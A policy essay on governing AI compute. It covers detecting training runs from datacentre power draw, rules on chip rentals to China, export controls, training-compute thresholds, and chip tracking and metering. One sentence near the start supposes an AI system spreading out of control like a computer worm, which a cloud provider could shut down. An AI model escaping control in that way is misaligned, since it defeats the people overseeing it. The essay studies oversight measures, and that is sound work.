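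*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests the same idea on the power use of a whole data centre. During a typical large training run, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle in step, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In simulations, two power readings a second were enough to detect at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

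They then tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each cycle enormously. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small-scale tests, this trick also made training use 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute. The results are encouraging, but they come from simulations and small experiments, and nobody has yet shown that the detection method would catch a determined operator at a real site.

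A provider that finds a customer breaking the rules can cut it off at once. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could also shut down an AI system that was spreading out of control like a computer worm. Chip sellers have no such power unless the chips contain a remote lock. But a customer that has already trained a model and downloaded the weights keeps the model after being cut off.

### Renting to criminals and terrorists

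If the goal is to keep a dangerous ability from terrorists, renting chips to the public is safer than selling them. A group that buys eight chips can use them secretly for years, whereas renting them requires opening an account and paying, which leaves a record. The provider can also end the rental if the police identify the customer.

A dangerous rental can be very small. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, needs roughly 2,200 gigabytes of memory, about as much as a single server with eight Nvidia B300 chips provides. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a B300 cost $7.19 an hour to rent in late November. The whole server would cost about $9,700 a week, an ordinary order for a large provider. The compute needed for misuse will probably not be unusual enough for a provider to notice, according to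 *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026).

How much a provider can do about misuse depends on what it rents out. If it runs the model for the customer, software can check requests automatically and save records only when there are strong signs of misuse. If the customer rents bare chips and runs its own model, the provider normally does not see the requests.

Most proposals for customer checks deliberately exclude small rentals. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require providers to verify their largest customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would set a compute threshold for these checks and adjust it over time, aiming to cover only developers of the most advanced models. Heim and colleagues similarly have in mind customers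 whose projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Such checks would help a government monitor frontier AI development, but they would miss someone renting a single server.

A government could instead require an identity check for every rental of AI chips, however small. This would discourage careless criminals and help the police trace an attacker. It would also affect many more people, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation has objected that customer checks conflict with privacy rules. The checks would not reliably stop a capable attacker, who could use a stolen identity or find a provider in a country without them. They are probably still worth having for small rentals, because they cost much less than inspecting what every customer does.

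### Renting to a rival country

If the goal is to preserve a lead, all the compute a rival can use matters, whether owned or rented. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia can help train its model just as well as one it owns in Shanghai. By ChinaTalk's figures, if China lost all its rented compute, the largest possible American advantage would rise from about sixfold to about tenfold.

Chinese companies have rented chips on a large scale. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to TechSpot, which cites the Financial Times. They moved more of this work abroad after the United States restricted the H20 chip in April 2025. Tan reports that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200 chips, and that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have contracts for five to seven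 years. At least eleven Chinese organisations with links to the state have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

The size of a rental affects what the renter can train. Tan's example is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia for financial and scientific AI. He reports an argument that this many chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That is true of today's largest models, but if the chips were B200s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they could do in about four months as much arithmetic as it took to train GPT-4.

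Supporters of controls on renting say that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip and allow its use over a network. Tan also sets out several reasons to allow renting:

- The United States could end rentals quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but it can use this threat only once.
- American intelligence agencies may learn about Chinese AI from what happens on American companies' servers.
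- A ban would encourage China to replace American chips sooner.
- China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, as it did in 2025. It makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need.

The first reason supports renting over selling, since nobody can switch off a chip that is already in a Chinese data centre unless it has a remote lock. It is a weaker reason to keep renting on a large scale. By the time the United States ended the rentals, Chinese companies would already have the models they had trained on the rented chips, and American officials might not recognise the right moment to act. Outsiders cannot easily judge the value of the intelligence. But Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer to rent outside the United States because American agencies can collect information more easily at home, which suggests the agencies learn less from these rentals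 than they would like.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the US government released a rule requiring its permission for large chip rentals to China. The rule took effect three days later and also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The full text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

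A company now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or transfer them abroad, if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. Officials will decide each application individually.

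"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate *total processing performance* (TPP), a measure of the combined speed of the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them so that they work as a unit. If linked centres were counted separately, an operator could avoid the limit by dividing one large cluster between several buildings.

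The rule also covers data centres that change customers. For example, an operator that bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks needs a licence if it later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese AI company. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to American chips in future.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, need no licence. A company like ByteDance could use the same chips for recommendations and for training a language model, so operators will need some way to tell what their customers are using the chips for.

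The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the US government considers the risk of smuggling there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes one case behind these concerns. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American authorities suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China.

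### What 12,000,000 TPP allows

A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. The server version of Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit therefore allows about 760 H100s or H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed, or about 330 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

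At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 760 H100s do about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The table shows how long they would take to complete training runs of different sizes.

| Training run | FLOP | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 10²⁰ | 6 minutes |
| Proposed worldwide maximum (Scher and colleagues) | 10²⁴ | 39 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Half the size of GPT-4's | 10²⁵ | Just over a year |
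| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years |
| Five times the size of GPT-4's | 10²⁶ | 11 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times, because the chips do such operations twice as fast. Even so, a Chinese company that stayed within the limit could not train a model the size of today's largest in a useful time. It could still adapt existing models, run many experiments and train a model like DeepSeek-V3.

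The limit therefore suits a frontier-relative goal, because it makes it harder for Chinese companies to keep up with the leaders and leaves smaller customers alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that the rule will also help prevent cyberattacks and the development of weapons of mass destruction. It may help where a government needs a frontier model for such work, but will do little against a small group. In six minutes, a customer within the limit could do all the arithmetic used to train AlphaFold. It could also run 27 separate copies of Kimi K3. A terrorist group in a country without an arms embargo could rent even more without triggering the rule.

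The limit is also generous for running models. The intelligence agency in the earlier example, which wanted a reasoning model to analyse ten million messages a day, would need fewer than 500 H100s. This limit alone would not stop it, though other American rules restrict sales to foreign armed forces and intelligence services. TPP also doesn't measure memory speed, which matters a great deal when a model generates text. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its memory is about 40 per cent faster.

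A company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Training a single model across all ten sites would be slow and difficult, and networking the sites closely enough to make it practical might make them count as linked. Running ten copies of a finished model would be easy, because the copies do not need to communicate. Chinese companies may therefore train more of their models at home and run more of them abroad. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects this shift.

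The two goals would require different limits over time. The government would have to cut the limit by about two-thirds every year to keep a given ability out of reach as training becomes more efficient. To preserve a lead, it could leave the limit alone, or even raise it as the largest training runs grow.

### Slower releases

The Business Times reports that Moonshot, which normally releases a major model every six months, expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas compute. Its rival Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026. The new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later.

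When a company lengthens the interval between releases, its average lag grows by half the added time, provided each new model is as close to the frontier on its release day as before. If Moonshot went from a release every six months to one every year, its best model would be six months old on average instead of three. Moonshot would then be about three months further behind on average, and six months further behind just before each release. It would fall behind by more if the shortage of compute also made its models worse.

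The reports come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's forecast assumes that it loses all its overseas compute, which the rule does not require. Z.ai's delay also began before the rule took effect, and one source blamed it partly on American companies' better defences against distillation. Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights, and says a new design makes it as good as models three or four times its size. The restrictions will probably slow Chinese companies, but it is too early to say by how much.

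### Objections from industry and host countries

The rule has already affected the companies that build and run data centres. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It also says that Nvidia has told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks have suspended related loans. Other sources have not yet confirmed these reports.

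Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises such companies, suggests they consider sending the government comments by 19 January 2027 on the 12,000,000 limit and how the rule adds up linked data centres. The firm also thinks the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged. Companies that signed long contracts when the government's published advice allowed them have a reasonable complaint, and 90 days is not long to replace a large customer.

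Host governments have responded cautiously. Singapore said it does not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres since 2021, told its data centres to comply with the US rules, and some analysts fear that growth will slow (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). Some experts also worry about damage to Southeast Asia's reputation and AI plans (CNA, 2026, *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*).

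These countries cannot easily refuse, because those that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter limits on chips under the rule. Tan warns that, in the longer term, expensive checks on customers could lead data centres in other countries to buy Chinese chips instead. China has few chips to export now, so this risk will grow only if it produces more.

Some operators are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting a B300 fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and late November. If the loss of Chinese customers caused that fall, the rule has made renting slightly cheaper for everyone else, including American developers and any criminals who rent chips.

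### Rentals inside the United States

The rule controls exports, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre in Texas. Tan noted in May 2026 that BIS has little power over such rentals, because a sale to an American company operating in the United States is not an export. He also warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent American ones.

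The proposed Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by treating remote access as an export. The House of Representatives passed one version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, published in August 2026, reports that some lawmakers wanted to add parts of this bill and three related ones to the annual defence bill. The act would give BIS the authority to write rules for rentals and to punish American or foreign companies that broke them, but it would not itself ban any rentals.

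If Congress passes the act, BIS will have to decide which customers to check and how thoroughly. US government auditors have found that BIS is already struggling to enforce its rules on physical chips, so cloud companies would have to do most of the checking. They would face customers who hide behind shell companies, disguise their location or divide their work among several providers. Tan proposes starting with companies already on American blacklists, auditing customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, and reviewing licences only for clusters large enough to train frontier models.

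That plan would be affordable and would let American companies keep selling video streaming, data storage and other ordinary services to Chinese customers. But it would miss nearly everyone who might rent a single server to plan a crime. To find those customers, a government would need a separate system, with simple identity checks for small rentals and a quick way for the police to ask providers about a suspect.

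## Which risk does each compute policy address?

The American limit on chip rentals holds back Chinese AI companies but does not stop a criminal who rents a single server. Four questions help find such mismatches in any compute policy: whom it restricts, what quantity it limits, whether the limit changes as technology improves, and which of the three risks (misuse, a rival's military advantage and loss of control) falls if the policy works. The last question leaves out smuggling and weak enforcement because a policy that restricts the wrong people would fail even if it were fully enforced.

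### Limits on chip performance

Export limits on chips restrict countries and their companies. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026), officials normally refuse licences to ship advanced AI chips to China, Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, or to companies from those places. These limits do not affect a terrorist group that is in any other country or needs only a gaming chip.

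The limits apply to the speed of a single chip. Under a January rule (BIS 2026), officials review applications to export a chip to China and Macau case by case if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but the B200, which is more than twice as fast, does not. The memory limit addresses the gap in earlier rules that Nvidia used when it designed the H20. But the H200 still falls below that limit, even though it is better than the H20 at both training and running models.

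The speed limit has risen quickly. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of the H20, whose TPP is about 2,400. Nine months later it was willing to consider sales of chips almost nine times as fast. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that export controls should evolve with technology. Raising the limit makes sense if the aim is to keep Chinese companies some distance behind, because American companies have meanwhile moved on to faster chips. But to keep a particular ability out of reach, officials would have had to cut the limit by more than half over those nine months, because the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year.

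Buyers can also combine many slower chips, though this takes more electricity and networking. A limit on chip speed alone therefore makes compute more expensive without capping how much buyers can get. The January rule also limits the number of chips, to 50 per cent of American shipments according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

If performance limits work, they mainly reduce the military risk from a rival. They might also make loss of control less likely, but only if American companies use the extra time to be careful. They do almost nothing about misuse.

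### Controls on chipmaking equipment

Toner told 80,000 Hours that the case for controlling chipmaking equipment is more straightforward than the case for controlling chips. She judges a control by what the buyer would do instead. Refusing to sell another country light bulbs would achieve nothing, because many other countries sell them. But only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and the companies that sell chip-design software are mostly American. American Action Forum reports that the United States, Europe and Japan create 89 per cent of the value added in chipmaking equipment.

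Controls on chipmaking machines restrict a country's whole chip industry by limiting how many chips it can make and how good they are. Officials need to revise these controls less often than limits on chips. If they block one generation of machines, the country falls further behind without any new rules as chipmakers elsewhere buy the next generation, until it learns to build its own machines.

Equipment controls work slowly, because a factory can keep using the machines it already has. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to make them work faster. It would bar ASML from servicing machines in China as well as selling them, which puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Without parts and repairs, installed machines would gradually stop working. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed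 U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) adds that the bill covers immersion deep ultraviolet machines, an older technology than extreme ultraviolet, and gives allies 150 days to align their own controls.

The allies are unhappy about the bill. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner raised serious concerns, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. Washington needs their cooperation because an American ban cannot achieve much if Dutch and Japanese companies keep selling. Toner complains that officials have been so occupied with chips that they have not implemented the existing equipment controls very rigorously, and have granted many licences.

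Controls on chipmaking equipment reduce the risk from a rival state more over a decade than over the next year or two. They do not reduce the risk from terrorists, who do not make chips. Even against a state, they probably only delay its progress. American Action Forum notes that Western export controls during the Cold War delayed adversaries' access to technology but did not prevent it.

Equipment controls also affect loss-of-control risk, because they might change how long governments can build monitoring into the world's AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that this is possible only while a few companies make nearly all of those chips. The controls might prolong that period by slowing China's chip industry, or shorten it by giving China more reason to build one. Toner thinks the controls added little to that motive, because China had decided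 by 2015 at the latest that it could not rely on American suppliers.

### Training-compute thresholds

Export controls do not restrict what American developers train, but a training-compute threshold applies even to the leading ones. A law sets a number of FLOP, and a developer whose training run exceeds it must report the run, test the model or take other precautions.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered cloud companies with clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but thresholds are still used elsewhere.

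| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, most models | 10²⁶ | Developer reports to the government | Revoked |
| US executive order, biological models | 10²³ | Developer reports to the government | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents | In force |
| California's 2025 law | 10²⁶ | Developer must report serious incidents, and the largest must publish a safety framework | In force |
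| Proposed international agreements | 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ | Nobody may train the model | Proposals only |

The European threshold is now backed by penalties. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine their developers for the first year (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

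In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has not passed such a law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would set different duties for developers of different sizes (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By December there were three serious bills, one of which would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

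#### Should the threshold go up or down?

The EU's threshold dates from 2023, and almost everyone agrees that it is out of date. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. France and Germany want to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Ansari cites a recommendation of 10²⁶ FLOP with regular reviews.

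Whether the EU should raise its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP depends on the risk it wants to address. If it wanted to keep covering models as capable as those that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency means the threshold should have fallen to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by now. If it wanted to cover only models as close to the frontier as those were, the threshold should have risen. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* puts the growth in compute for leading training runs at four to five times a year up to 2024. If that growth continued, the threshold should now be about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After three years, the thresholds needed for the two goals are about 2,500 times apart.

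DeepSeek-V3 scores higher than GPT-4 but falls well below the European compute threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds. Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission can still classify such a model by its capabilities, including after an alert from its scientific panel, but only if someone notices the model first.

The American reporting threshold for biological models was 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower than the general one, which was sensible for a specialised risk. But AlphaFold used only a thousandth of that amount. Eight H100s running at 30 per cent of their rated speed would need well over a year to reach the threshold, so a small group could do a great deal of biological work without reporting anything.

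#### Ways around a threshold

Developers can also get more out of a model without a larger training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach frontier abilities below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and letting it compute for longer when it answers. In its example, a system that makes repeated attempts or reasons at length might need only 10²⁴ FLOP of training for an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶. The EU counts compute for fine-tuning and for generating training data as well as for the main training run, which helps address fine-tuning. But neither the EU nor the revoked American order attached any duty to the compute used to run a model.

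Ansari finds that regulators also rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

A reporting threshold helps a government identify which companies to question and test, but any safety benefit depends on what the government then does. It suits loss of control best, since the largest training runs are the most likely to produce new and poorly understood systems. It can help with misuse if testing leads a company to add safeguards or delay publishing a model's weights. It does little about a rival abroad, unless the rival wants to sell its models in the regulated market.

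Some people want to ban training runs above the threshold instead of requiring developers to report them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a maximum size for a training run. These maximums differ by up to a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of the proposals also cap the speed of a cluster. The stricter cap is 10¹⁹ operations a second, at which a developer would need more than three years to complete the largest permitted run. That would give inspectors plenty of time to find it.

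### Tracking and locking chips

Tracking where chips are could help a government check whether companies obey its limits. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may add to the annual defence bill, would require sellers to verify the location of advanced chips. They could use inspections, statements from companies or signals to and from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The American chip industry's association has called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it.

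Nvidia has since announced some tracking voluntarily. In December it said that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies chips' identity and location (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026)). Two days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026)). Tracking is evidently feasible for customers who cooperate. But a smuggler could disconnect a chip, and officials would then know it was missing but not where it was.

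Location checks restrict smugglers and their customers, and they don't set a compute limit that would need updating. They could help considerably against a rival. If tracking had kept out all the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's middle estimate, the largest possible American advantage in compute would be roughly 8 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. They do very little against misuse, because a terrorist who legally buys eight chips and keeps them at home passes every check.

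#### Counting what a chip computes

A chip could also measure or limit its own work. Ansari assesses 20 possible hardware controls and concludes that such metering still needs research and development. In one design, engineers would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across a chip. Each would count down an allowance of computation and block the chip's essential functions when it ran out. Together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. Another design puts the AI chip and a separate supervising processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The cheapest option is to use H100s' existing performance counters, but engineers built those for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably defeat them.

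Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to include them. If companies started now, metering would become useful between 2032 and 2034, which is too late to rely on if takeoff comes sooner.

Unlike export rules, metering would let a regulator reduce the computing allowance on chips that had already been sold. The regulator could in principle keep a dangerous ability out of reach by cutting allowances every year as training became more efficient. But the allowances would eventually become too small for ordinary customers, and attackers could turn to older chips or gaming chips that have no meters.

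Metering is more promising for an agreement to limit large training runs everywhere. Ansari suggests aiming for chips that reveal tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than chips that nobody can tamper with. Detection can deter a government, which risks losing the agreement if it is caught tampering, but not a terrorist group, which has no such agreement.

### When the measure becomes the purpose

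Three of these policies mainly serve the contest with China, and none is very good against terrorism, although officials often cite terrorism to justify controls on compute. Gupta and Reddie think this mismatch arose because the US government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent. Biden's order, for example, warned of biological weapons and cyberattacks, but its reporting rules applied to models based on the number of operations used to train them. Officials could count operations and inspect chips much more easily than they could judge what a model would do in the wrong hands, so they came to treat limiting compute as the goal.

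Gupta and Reddie argue that because there was no agreed harm to measure, nobody had to show that the danger had changed before relaxing the rules. When the Commerce Department decided in 2025 to drop the AI Diffusion Rule, it mainly cited the burden on American industry and the damage to diplomacy. The government later approved H200 sales to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Kessler said those sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is an industrial aim. The French and German campaign to raise the European threshold shows the same tendency.

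Toner's account of how the justification for chip controls shifted, from China's military to its advanced AI and then to market share in chips, supports this criticism. She told 80,000 Hours that opposition to China was one of the few things Washington could agree on, so politicians could support a policy that hurt China without agreeing on its goal or how to tell whether it was working. For example, selling the H200 to China hardly matters to someone worried about small chips on Chinese drones, but it is a setback for someone worried about China's ability to build advanced AI and a success for someone who wants American companies to dominate the chip market.

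Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by what people intend and what a system can demonstrably do. Testers would check, for instance, whether a model can design a new toxic molecule rather than just describe a nerve agent. If tests showed that a dangerous application could run on a cluster of mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would immediately update its thresholds to cover those chips.

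The tests are a good idea, but using them to set chip limits would bring back the problem in Toner's uranium example, because the department would eventually have to control gaming chips. Test results are more useful for deciding which models need safeguards. A better definition might not have saved the earlier rules either, because a government that wants to sell chips can change a definition as easily as a number. Gupta and Reddie accept that compute matters and that companies could learn to do well on the tests without being safe.

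Defenders of thresholds have a good reply to part of the criticism. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer examination, and recommends a way to update the threshold. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, when there is no finished model to test, and the filter spares small companies and universities most of the regulatory burden. The European law works roughly this way, since a large training run creates only a presumption of high capability. This defense is weaker for export limits on chips, because officials have to decide about a sale before anyone has trained a model to examine.

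An imperfect control can also serve several purposes. A register of large data centres, for example, could help officials catch smugglers, estimate a rival's strength and verify an agreement to slow down. It could be worth having even if it isn't the best tool for any of these. But one control can serve several purposes only when they require the same action. The government cannot allow a chip to be sold to China to gain market share and also keep it out of China to preserve a lead in compute.

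### The policies compared

The risks in the last column are those each policy would reduce most if people obeyed it.

| Policy | Whom it restricts | What it limits | Does the limit move with technology? | Main risk reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export limits on chip performance | China, embargoed countries and their companies | Speed of each chip | Only when officials revise it, most recently upwards | Rival's military advantage |
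| Controls on chipmaking equipment | A country's chip industry | Number and quality of chips it can make | The gap widens until the country builds its own machines | Rival's military advantage, over many years |
| Training-compute thresholds for reporting or testing | Developers of the largest models, including the leaders | Nothing directly; extra duties begin above a number of FLOP | No, so it covers more models each year | Loss of control, and some misuse |
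| Location tracking | Smugglers and their customers | Where chips can operate | It has no numerical limit | Rival's military advantage |
| On-chip metering and locks | Everyone whose chips have them | Computation each chip can do | Regulators could change it after sale | Loss of control, if rivals and leaders both accept it |
| Cloud rules | Companies from China and embargoed countries | Combined speed of the chips they rent | No, unless officials revise it | Rival's military advantage |
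| Sales quotas | Chinese buyers | Number of chips they can import | Yes, if tied to American sales | Rival's military advantage |

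## Can one chip regime both deny a capability and preserve a lead?

Suppose a government sets one limit on training runs to keep a dangerous ability from terrorists and another to keep a rival country a steady distance behind the frontier. Both limits start at 10²⁶ FLOP. Like the European threshold, the limit for terrorists must fall as algorithms improve, here to a third of its level each year. The limit for the rival can rise as the largest training runs grow, here fourfold a year.

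| Year | Limit that denies the ability (FLOP) | Limit that preserves the lead (FLOP) | How many times apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 12 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 144 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 1,728 |

These growth rates are close to recent estimates, and changing them a little still leaves the limits far apart. If the largest runs grew only 3.3-fold a year, as the world's total AI compute has, the limits would differ by a factor of about 970 after three years. With fivefold growth, they would differ by a factor of 3,375.

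Leaving the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP is a poor compromise. After three years, a developer at the limit could build a model that would originally have taken 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the limit would no longer deny the capability. A rival held to the same limit would use one sixty-fourth as much compute as the largest runs, which is stricter than a steady lead requires. A fixed limit suits only a government that wants its lead to keep growing.

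The United States has tried to keep both a steady lead and the largest possible one. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), American policymakers before 2022 generally aimed to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. The Biden administration then aimed for "as large of a lead as possible", using a fixed limit on chip speed that it later tightened. The second Trump administration has moved back towards a steady lead and reportedly plans to sell China chips about 18 months behind the best.

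### Whom to restrict, what to sell and what to reveal

A limit aimed at terrorists has to apply in Belgium and Texas as well as in Iran, because an attacker can buy eight chips almost anywhere. The world's AI chips would fill more than two million eight-chip servers, and a government would have to know who was using each one to deny terrorists a capability. A limit aimed at China only has to cover Chinese companies and the countries through which chips might reach them.

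The two goals also conflict over older chips. If American companies train their models on much faster chips, selling H200s to China may leave the United States comfortably ahead. But an older chip with enough memory can still run a finished model well, and each sale adds to the stock that criminals might buy or rent. The extra supply hardly matters to a small group, which can already find the few chips it needs. The greater danger probably comes from open-weight models. Chinese companies train most of the best ones, so chips that help them also improve the models anyone can download.

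Companies face a similar choice about information. Suppose an American company discovers that its newest model can shut down a widely used controller in water-treatment plants. It could protect its lead by keeping the model and its training method secret, and still protect the plants by telling their operators, including those in China, about the flaw. The operators do not need to know how the company trained the model. A warning about a general ability reveals more to rivals. If the company announced that a model trained on 10²⁷ FLOP could guide a novice through making a virus, governments would know to prepare, but rivals would learn that the ability was within reach and roughly how much computing power it required.

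The United States also needs help from the country it is restricting. American safeguards do not apply to open-weight models published by Chinese companies, so only China can ensure that these models are tested before release and withheld if necessary. China has its own reasons to do so, since terrorists could use the same models against Chinese power stations.

The United States and China have begun to talk about such risks. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that he had given no details. The public accounts do not describe a commitment by either country to hold back a dangerous model.

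Washington restricted chip rentals in the same month as the Shenzhen talks, and Congress was considering three more controls that Beijing had denounced in July, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

Countries can restrict each other and still cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s while Western governments limited technology exports to the Soviet bloc. But that treaty let both superpowers keep their nuclear weapons, while most other countries agreed not to acquire any. Under an agreement on open-weight models, Chinese companies would have to give up one of their best ways of winning users abroad.

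Washington could offer chips in exchange, for example by licensing H200s only to companies that test their models for dangerous abilities before publishing them. This would give up some of its lead to reduce misuse. The offer would not have been very attractive in late 2026, when Beijing was blocking most H200 imports.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in its last days in office, was the most ambitious attempt to serve several goals with one set of rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two aims, keeping advanced AI from malicious actors and giving trusted users access to the best American models and large clusters of chips.

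CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains how the rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy unlimited chips. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country, from Switzerland and India to Yemen, had a quota equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. A company from a middle-tier country could get up to 320,000 by the end of 2027 if it met strict security requirements. American companies that wanted a general licence to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI compute at home and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

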